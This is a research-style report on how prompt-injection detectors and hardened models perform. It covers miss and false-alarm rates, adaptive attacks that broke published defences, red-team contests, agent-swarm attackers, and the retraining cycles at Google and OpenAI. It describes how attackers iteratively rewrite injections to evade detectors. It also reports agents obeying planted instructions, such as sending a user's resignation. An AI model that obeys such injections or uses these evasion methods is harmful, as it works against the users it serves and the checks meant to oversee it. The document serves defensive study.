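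The detection rate from a single test is a poor guide to how many attacks a detector will catch in a company's own inbox. The same version of Protect AI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections in Fomin's test, 49% of attacks in Li and Liu's, and 86% in PIDS-Bench, the benchmark by Shire and Kim. Some of the difference arises because the tests used different mixes of attack types.

### Confident misses at a fixed threshold

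Operators choose a detection threshold once, usually on whatever test data they have, and then use it on everything. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) reproduced this with Protect AI's detector and both sizes of PromptGuard 2, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a set of harmless standalone prompts and then keeping it fixed.

The attacks in documents came from BIPIA, a benchmark that adds an instruction to the end of an email or table. Biswas separated instructions to insert scams or misinformation from instructions that only change what the model does, for example by making it reply in code or another language.

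| | Protect AI | PromptGuard 2, 86M | PromptGuard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Changed behaviour in documents missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% |

The detectors handled jailbreaks well but missed most instructions that looked innocent. The stranger's request for the budget is more like the innocent-looking ones. Meta deliberately limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit attack techniques, so some of these misses are by design, but a company that installs it as general protection would still be exposed.

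Biswas's main interest was in how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack. If $p_i$ is the score of attack $i$ and $M$ is the set of missed attacks, Biswas defines severity as

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i).$$

A severity near 1 means that the detector scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every kind of attack with at least ten misses. High values were to be expected, because a missed attack must score below the threshold and the thresholds were tiny. At the larger PromptGuard 2's threshold of 0.004, for example, severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and gives better evidence. Missed attacks scored between about 0.001 and 0.007 on average, two to thirty times lower than the threshold. Passing doubtful emails to a person would therefore not catch many of these attacks,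 because the detector scores them too low to seem doubtful.

The format of an attack seems to account for part of the problem. Biswas found that Protect AI's detector gave innocently worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they appeared on their own, but 0.07 when they appeared inside ordinary documents. PromptGuard 2's scores were close to zero in both cases. Biswas concludes that these detectors react to harmful content rather than to whether an instruction has been planted.

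Choosing a new threshold on the new documents made these detectors perform worse. Protect AI's detector gave harmless documents such high scores that a threshold high enough to leave 99% of them unflagged missed 98% of the scams and misinformation and 99% of the attacks that changed behaviour. Its AUC on documents was about 0.43, which means that harmless documents tended to score higher than attacked ones, and no choice of threshold can fix that. Biswas also tested a language model as a judge. It missed 80% of the attacks that changed behaviour, but its AUC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold could have caught some of the attacks it missed.

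Biswas ran the document attacks on two small language models with no other defence, and a little over 40% worked. The attacks that a detector missed generally worked about as often as the ones it caught, so the misses would have mattered in practice.

These results come from 210 document attacks in one benchmark, BIPIA. Biswas excluded the categories that ask for ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to give those low scores. The choice of categories is debatable, since instructions to translate the answer were kept, and a different choice would change the miss rates.

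### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Some of the clearest evidence about how detectors handle unfamiliar text concerns false alarms. Li and Liu built NotInject to measure these false alarms, which they call over-defence. In their example, Protect AI's detector flagged a question about whether it's all right to ignore a warning in some code, apparently because of the word "ignore".

To find such words, they ranked every word by its frequency in ordinary text and again by its frequency in attacks. For a word $w$ they computed

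$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w),$$

where $R_b$ is its rank in the benign text and $R_m$ its rank in the malicious text, counting from the most frequent. A word in 2,000th place in ordinary text and 50th in attacks would get 1,950, a sign that attackers use it unusually often. A language model and three human evaluators then removed words with no real connection to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of these words each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results.

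Four open-source detectors, including Protect AI's and the first PromptGuard, classified fewer than 60% of the NotInject sentences correctly, not much better than chance. Llama Guard 3 and a commercial product, Lakera Guard, did well on NotInject but less well at catching attacks. Biswas later found that the larger version of the second PromptGuard flagged 19% of the sentences and the smaller version flagged 13%.

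Li and Liu raised InjecGuard's accuracy on NotInject to 87% by retraining it on harmless sentences built from the tokens it had wrongly flagged. They avoided training on NotInject itself, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test sentences from similar prompts, building each sentence around one, two or three suspicious words. Some of the improvement may come from that resemblance.

Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench gives some reason to think so. They trained three detectors on 27,093 texts, and also tested four that other developers had released. Their headline measure was $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that are attacks) with recall $R$ (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

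$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The researchers' best detector, a fine-tuned version of a small model called DeBERTa, scored 0.988 on held-out texts from familiar sources, where a score of 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts. On two sets of harmless prompts about security, instructions and similar subjects, it flagged far more: 31% of 872 prompts taken from public collections, and 48% of 600 that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

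When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts of the second type to the training data, the false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The number of prompts added, from 100 to 419, made no clear difference. Extra training examples seem to help with harmless text written in the same way, and the public prompts were written differently. Shire and Kim didn't try adding harmless prompts that match the public ones, which might work better.

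Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem either. About a third of the harmless prompts in the two sets scored above 0.9, and most of the rest scored below 0.1. No threshold kept $F_1$ at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest rate the DeBERTa detector could reach at that $F_1$ was 23%.

The simplest of the three detectors, which only counts words and short phrases, gives some idea of what goes wrong. It treated "tool", "internal", "system" and "disregard" as strong signs of an attack, and gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a hijack-resistant system prompt. The larger detectors may rely on similar words, but Shire and Kim haven't shown that they do.

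These prompts were chosen for their subject matter, so the false-alarm rate in an ordinary inbox should be lower than 31%. The rate for a company's security team might be closer to that figure. If the employee who asked for a summary works on that team, the detector may remove half of the morning's discussion of last week's phishing attempt.

### Where detectors did cope

Detectors performed well on some unfamiliar data. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without training on them, and its accuracy on SafeGuard hardly changed. In PIDS-Bench, a detector based on DistilBERT, another small model, caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language.

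Each of these results needs qualifying. The probe on the smaller of the two Qwen models caught none of InjecAgent's attacks, and a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 29% or 65%, depending on the layer. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks written in the language of computer code, while the word-counting detector caught 91.6%. DistilBERT also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, though the share varied widely between training runs. The attacks in PIDS-Bench's specialist fields may also have been fairly easy to detect, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both them and many of the training examples.

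Biswas tested whether a detector's success on new attacks can be predicted from how different their text looks. He trained a classifier to distinguish standalone injections from each other type of attack. The classifier separated every type almost perfectly, including the jailbreaks, which the detectors handled well. At least on this measure, how different an attack looks has little to do with how hard it is to detect, so a company would have to test its detector on its own kind of text to know how well it works.

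### The alarm count can hide a failure

Even a company that watches its detector closely may not notice when the detector stops working, because attacks are usually a tiny share of the items it checks. In an example with invented numbers, a detector checks a million items a day, 100 of which are attacks, and it flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless items. If it stopped catching attacks entirely but flagged harmless items at the same rate, its daily flags would fall only from 10,089 to 9,999.

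It then catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Attackers might also switch to a style the detector doesn't recognise, reducing its detection rate to 60%. The table repeats the calculation for a detector that flags only 0.1% of harmless items.

| Harmless items flagged | Attacks detected | Caught | Missed | False alarms | All alarms | Alarms that are real |
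|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 60 | 40 | 9,999 | 10,059 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 5.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the detector misses four times as many attacks, but the number of alarms falls by only 0.3%. If false alarms occur independently, the daily total typically varies by about 100, so nobody would notice 30 fewer. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% makes the alarms far more useful, since about one in twelve is now real. But the failure is still hard to spot, because the total falls by 2.8%, which is about as much as it varies on an ordinary day.

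Shire and Kim made a similar calculation for their DeBERTa detector, using its error rates on familiar data. If one item in ten is an attack, 89% of the detector's alarms are correct. That share falls to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. The detector had an $F_1$ of 0.988 on a test where more than half the items were attacks.

Standard summary measures are just as uninformative when attacks are rare. A detector that flags nothing would be 99.99% accurate in the example above. Calibration error, which compares a detector's scores with how often items with those scores really are attacks, has the same weakness. Biswas proves that $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ items can add at most $m/N$ to this error. If the detector were nearly certain that all 100 attacks were harmless, the error would rise by at most 0.0001.

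A jump in false alarms is much easier to notice. In Biswas's test, the larger PromptGuard 2 flagged 15% of harmless documents at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless text. At that rate, a million harmless documents would produce about 145,000 alarms, and the operator would surely raise the threshold. By Biswas's figures, returning to 1% false alarms would increase the share of scams and misinformation that the detector missed from 22% to 68%, and the share of changes in behaviour it missed from 69% to 96%. Because false alarms would be back to normal, the operator might reasonably think the problem was solved.

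### How common injections are

The invented rate of 100 attacks per million items may be too high for web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses came from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They reviewed the matches partly by hand and partly by grouping similar ones, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

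Most of these weren't attacks like the forwarded budget. In a slightly larger collection that included other sources, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 instructions meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 meant to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 meant to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the injections had their highest success rate, 8%, on smaller models that received the page as plain text.

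Google described a similar search in *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. They also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, most of which looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google gives no overall rate, but reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

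Both searches also flagged harmless text on a large scale, a form of over-defence. Only 43% of Khodayari and colleagues' matches were real injections, and the benign text they had to rule out included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Google likewise says that a naive search finds mostly harmless material, much of it in research papers and security blogs. The open web may well contain more discussion of prompt injection than attempts at it.

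At 8 injections per million pages, a detector with an illustrative detection rate of 90% and false positive rate of 1% would catch about 7 injections and raise about 10,000 false alarms per million pages, or roughly 1,400 for each injection caught. A one-third increase in injections would hardly change this. An agent that browses widely therefore needs a detector with a false positive rate far below 1%. Fomin's and Biswas's results suggest that detectors struggle to keep the rate that low on unfamiliar text without missing most attacks.

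These counts are a poor guide to how often the email assistant will be attacked, however. Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would have missed anything worded like the stranger's email. Common Crawl doesn't include private inboxes or, as Google notes, most social media. An injection on a web page reaches whichever agent happens to visit, but someone who wants a particular company's budget can email that company directly, and the average rate across the web doesn't measure how often that happens.

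## Whether learned defences survive an attacker who adapts to them

An attacker who emails a company to get its budget can see whether the budget arrives, then reword the email and try again. The detectors that Fomin and Biswas tested missed many attacks that had not been written to evade them. An adaptive attacker writes attacks to evade the specific defence, so average accuracy no longer predicts whether they will succeed.

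Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a text $x$ gets past every defence and makes the assistant send the budget. Under ordinary distribution shift, attacks come from some collection $Q$ that differs from the training data, and the operator cares about the average, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[s(x)]$. An adaptive attacker is looking for

$$\max_{x \in X} s(x),$$

where $X$ is the set of texts that the attacker has the time and queries to try. Suppose there are a million ways to phrase the request for the budget, and a hardened model resists 99.9% of them. The average attack fails, but a thousand phrasings work and the attacker needs only one. Feedback speeds up the search, because near misses show which changes help.

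Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated this with a simple program that made random changes to an injection's text and kept the ones that helped. The original injection was crude and made Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number in 4% of test conversations. After 100 rounds, the injection still asked for the same thing but worked in 32% of the test conversations.

### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

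In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with one of three levels of access: full access to the model's parameters, access to its outputs with their probabilities, or access to the outputs alone. The attacker had plenty of computing power at every level. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works, since a defence that depends on a secret design may fail once the design leaks. Nasr and colleagues also didn't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure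 the resources required.

The researchers attacked most of the injection defences with an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight versions of an injection at a time. The researchers ran each version against the defended agent, a second model rated the result from 1 to 10, and Gemini used the ratings to write the next versions. If the defence was a detector, the search also received its score and verdict. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

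The table compares this search with a single fixed attack template from AgentDojo. Except where marked, the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and attributes any action that appears in both runs to an injection.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed when not under attack |
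|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign (its own model) | 2% by its developers' figures, 5% in this test | 96% | – | 73% |

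Meta SecAlign shows the widest gap between a published figure and the figure under adaptive attack. Its training made the model somewhat harder to break, as the search needed a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model it was built from. A determined attacker could easily make the extra 23 queries.

PIGuard did best among the detectors. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so it may have resisted attacks partly by blocking a lot of input, whether harmful or not. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

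The GPT-5 Mini results show how static tests can mislead. The fixed template never worked on that model, with or without a defence, so a static comparison would have shown a 0% attack success rate throughout. The adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. It did slightly better against Protect AI's detector than against no detector, but results varied a lot between runs, so the detector probably didn't help the attack.

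Against StruQ and DataSentinel, the researchers instead trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. It broke StruQ in every case they tried. DataSentinel also failed every time. The separate model still repeated its secret key, while the application's model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence. Attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

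Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but were not told which defence they faced, or whether there was one. They beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75%, and the participants together in 100%. The last figure slightly overstates people's advantage, since many of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run.

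Whether anyone succeeded is a better measure of a defence than the share of entries that succeeded, which is much harder to interpret. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, that share was higher with the detector than without it. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 23.8% of entries succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without. A detector is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference presumably reflects who entered and how hard they tried.

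The researchers don't advise companies to remove their detectors, which they say are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They left CaMeL and similar designs out of the search because in most of these scenarios the agent can plan without reading the injection, so the attacks would certainly have failed.

### Eight additions to Gemini 2.0

The same pattern appears in Shi and colleagues' tests of Gemini 2.0, with two exceptions. They tested eight defences, one at a time, on the calendar version of their passport test. First they optimised injections against the undefended model and tried them on the defended one. Then they repeated the optimisation with the defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best of their three attack programs.

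| Defence | What it adds | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | A description of injections, with examples, before the data | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | A second model rewords the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | An instruction after the data not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
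| Perplexity filter | A block on improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Gemini checks for an injection itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Data classifier | A second model compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | A second model compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Across the 24 pairings of eight defences with three attack programs, the adaptive attack matched or beat the static one in 16 and did worse in the other eight, even though the attacker had more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the feedback too noisy for the search to find injections that work, although such injections still exist. An attacker can use either approach, so the higher of the two success rates is the better measure of a defence. By that measure, attacks could get past six of the eight defences at least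 66% of the time.

The perplexity filter failed even against attacks that weren't adapted to it. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time because it used ordinary language, which has low perplexity.

The warning and the user-instruction classifier held up much better. The classifier, which later filtered Gemini 2.5's training data, works like AlignmentCheck and never receives the untrusted text. Shi and colleagues suspect that the simple test made both defences look stronger than they are. If the employee had asked the assistant to deal with anything that needed a reply, the classifier would have had to accept many more actions as plausible.

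*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the defences it compared, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The static attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, taken from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

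### Public competitions

Contests give a developer hundreds of attackers with different ideas, which its own tests can't. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which people used direct and indirect attacks on 22 models, some of them unreleased. Its organiser, Gray Swan, then started the contest devoted to indirect injection that Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

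In most of that contest's 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Even so, 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13.

The successful attacks were often reusable. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction, and none of those collected against an open Qwen model worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. An attack that works on a well-defended model may therefore work on almost any other model.

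For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If participants had been running out of ideas, growth would have slowed.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them. The bounty could provide better evidence about complete products, including any safeguards outside the model.

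### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

A 1% success rate therefore gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, over a hundred attempts.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
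| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding. This is a real benefit if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but a small one if a program makes the attempts overnight.

The formula is wrong when some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that one assistant in ten is fooled by 10% of attempts and the other nine can't be fooled. The average success rate per attempt is again 1%. After a hundred attempts on each assistant, the attacker has almost certainly broken the vulnerable one, so the share of assistants broken levels off at 10% instead of reaching the 63% the formula gives.

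Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios should have been broken at least once, but only 35% were. Uneven effort could explain some of the difference, but Gray Swan's hundred-attempt test of Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, so some scenarios are probably much harder to break than others. A company's own assistant could therefore be easier or harder to break than the overall results suggest.

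Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate how well a defence holds up. The formula assigns the hundredth attempt the same chance of success as the first, but an adaptive attacker learns from the 99 failures.

### Newer models and a stronger attacker

By late 2026, both fixed attacks and human contests had become less informative about the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fail on less than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest, and ask whether this means the problem is solved.

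They built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could look up the best injections found so far. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320. The next table shows how often this attacker succeeded in 100 scenarios when its agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

| Model under attack | Broken within 150 queries | Broken within 320 queries |
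|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant than the other models here, including Google's own from earlier in the year. But its result depended heavily on which model ran the attacking agents. When they ran on any of the three Flash models instead, they didn't break Argon in any scenario within 150 queries. If Google had tested only with those attackers, it could have reported an attack success rate of zero.

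The attacker also improved when it could save strategies that had worked. Kurakin and colleagues ran the Argon attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies. It broke 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when it saved nothing and 95% when it carried successful strategies from one scenario to the next, as a real attacker surely would.

These figures don't measure harm, because the injected instruction asked for a random, harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions because a model that generally obeys injected instructions may still refuse to email a passport number to a stranger if it recognises the danger. A model that records a blood pressure reading might likewise refuse to forward the budget.

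They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left those defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a weaker attacker. This attacker succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries, while an older, openly available attack succeeded in 2. The two tests differed in too many ways to tell how far the outside defences account for the lower rate.

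So far, no learned defence appears to have kept successful attacks near zero in an independent test against an attacker this strong. Argon comes closest among the models above, but its developer ran the test. The user-instruction classifier's 3% also came from Google's own researchers, in a single simple scenario. Anthropic itself reported Claude Opus 5's perfect result in 129 browser scenarios.

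In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that survived was ordinary application code rather than a learned defence. It checked each response before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is presumably easiest when the software knows exactly which text must stay secret. The draft budget would be harder to protect this way, since a summary can reveal its contents in different words.

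This doesn't show that deterministic controls survive adaptive attacks in general. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether monitors that check an agent's actions would withstand them. They propose a test in which the attacker knows the policy and may try to forge the labels on data, talk the user into approving an action, or infer secrets from the program's behaviour. If attack success rates stayed near zero, they would take this as evidence that the newer controls are better than detectors and hardened models.

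### Whether a perfect filter is possible

The results so far concern particular defences, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to argue that no efficient filter can work for every model.

Their main result concerns a filter that examines prompts before they reach a model. The result assumes that innocent prompts are varied, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a certain amount of computation to solve. An attacker could hide an instruction inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

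Write $G$ for a source of innocent prompts, $G'$ for the attacker's source, and $F(x) = 1$ when the filter flags prompt $x$. The theorem states that for some model and some $G'$ that makes it produce harmful output, every fast filter satisfies

$$\left| \Pr_{x \sim G}[F(x) = 1] - \Pr_{x \sim G'}[F(x) = 1] \right| \approx 0.$$

The first term is the false positive rate and the second is the detection rate. If they are nearly equal, a filter that catches 90% of attacks also flags about 90% of innocent prompts.

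A second result covers filters on the model's output. For any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the models, but only when the harm is difficult to recognise. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make the model safe.

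They write about harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions, and usually have a malicious user in mind. The argument about prompts doesn't seem to depend on either assumption. The filter has no information about who wrote the text, and "harmful output" could also mean a command that sends the budget to a stranger, so in that sense the theorem applies to injection.

The proof's assumptions limit how far it applies to real products. It shows that a vulnerable model exists, but the model it uses is designed to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but point out that security flaws that once seemed artificial have later led to real thefts. PromptArmor also doesn't meet the assumption about speed when its judge is as large as the agent's model. The result about outputs has little bearing on the forwarded budget, because software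 can check the recipient against a list of approved addresses without judging how harmful the message is.

The theorems rule out a universal guarantee for fast input filters, but they don't explain why PromptGuard failed. Nasr and colleagues broke the detectors without cryptography, often with injections that read like routine office notices.

An attack can also consist of steps that are harmless on their own. Kurakin and colleagues give an example from a position paper by Glukhov and colleagues on the limits of censoring language models. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs for an administrator, but together they amount to a ransomware attack, in which the attacker locks someone's files and demands money to unlock them. If an injection made an agent carry out these steps, a detector that judges one action at a time could approve them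 all. AlignmentCheck also receives the agent's earlier actions, so it has a better chance of catching the attack unless the attacker spreads the steps over separate sessions.

### What real attackers can do

Defenders can fairly object that these tests give the attacker too many advantages. The stranger doesn't receive the detector's score, and may learn from an attempt only that no budget arrived. Fifty unusual emails from one address might also attract attention. Shi and colleagues deliberately assumed no rate limits or monitoring. Dziemian and colleagues let participants read the agent's earlier conversation and told them exactly which action to trigger. They describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn, and say they shouldn't be taken as a measure of security in real deployments.

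Hiding the details of a defence helps somewhat. On a Llama model, the search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with them. Hiding the model's reasoning also helped Gemini 4 Argon, which an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash broke in 8% of scenarios when the reasoning was visible and in none when it was hidden.

Limits on queries can stop some attacks, but an attacker can get around them by rehearsing elsewhere. In the scenarios where the search eventually beat PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 46 queries, so a company that blocked a sender after ten suspicious emails would have stopped many of those attacks. However, anyone can download an open detector, and anyone with a subscription can practise on the same commercial assistant that the company uses. OpenAI's GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending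 machine before it attacked the real one. After enough rehearsal, the attacker may need to send only one email, because a fixed text can work in conversations it wasn't developed on, as in Shi and colleagues' tests.

A company can make it harder for attackers to practise by using a detector or policy that outsiders can't obtain. None of these studies measured how much this protects against an attacker who practises on a similar system. It may not help much, since some attacks carried over from Opus 4.5 to every other model in the contest.

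The objection is strongest when attackers don't test their injections against the defence first. For an assistant that mainly encounters injections like those Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, the success rate of static attacks is the better guide. But an attacker who wants one company's budget has a reason to spend an evening and a few hundred queries on it, so the success rate of adaptive attacks is the one to plan for.

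## What continuous retraining achieves and what it costs

In nearly all of those tests, the attacker kept revising the attack while the defence stayed the same. Companies that retrain their defences can object that real attackers don't have unlimited time. If the stranger's request for the budget works on Monday, an update might stop it by Friday, and the stranger would have to try a different attack. How much this helps depends on how soon the update arrives and whether it stops more than that one email.

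### Google's cycle for Workspace

Google Workspace combines Gmail, Docs and an assistant based on Gemini, so it closely resembles the running example. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google finds new injections and updates its defences. Google learns of new injections from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and public sources such as blogs and social media. It also invites some researchers to attack features before release.

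Google's staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, record its technique and the harm it could do, and assign someone to deal with it. A tool called Simula then generates variants, which Google splits into a training set and a test set. Engineers use the new examples to retrain classifiers and harden Gemini. For defences that rely on prompting a language model, they rewrite the prompt instead.

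Retraining takes time, so Google also has quicker fixes. A central policy engine controls when the user must confirm an action, how the software cleans web addresses, and which tools the assistant may use one after another. Without training anything, engineers can change these settings or add a text pattern that blocks one specific attack. If the stranger had sent the same email to thousands of companies, a pattern could have started blocking copies while the classifiers were still in training, but a reworded email would probably have got through.

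To test an update, Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with the new defence switched on and then off. This is a sensible test, but Gavish doesn't give the results. The post's only figure is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which doesn't measure how many attacks still work. Gavish also writes that hardening has reduced the attack success rate without making Gemini less efficient, but doesn't say by how much. Google DeepMind did publish attack success rates for Gemini 2.5.

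Even good results would need cautious interpretation, because Simula generates both the training attacks and the test attacks. Shire and Kim found that extra training examples nearly eliminated a detector's false alarms on text written in the same way as those examples, but hardly changed them on other text. Google's classifiers might likewise do well on Simula's variants and badly on new attacks devised by outsiders.

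### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas

Atlas is a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle built around an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Before finalizing an injection, the attacker can test it in a simulator that returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, then revise the text and try again.

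Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first. Seeing the reasoning probably does help, since Kurakin and colleagues' attacker did worse when it couldn't see Gemini 4 Argon's.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks that had fooled the current one and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and it can feed in techniques it sees real attackers use.

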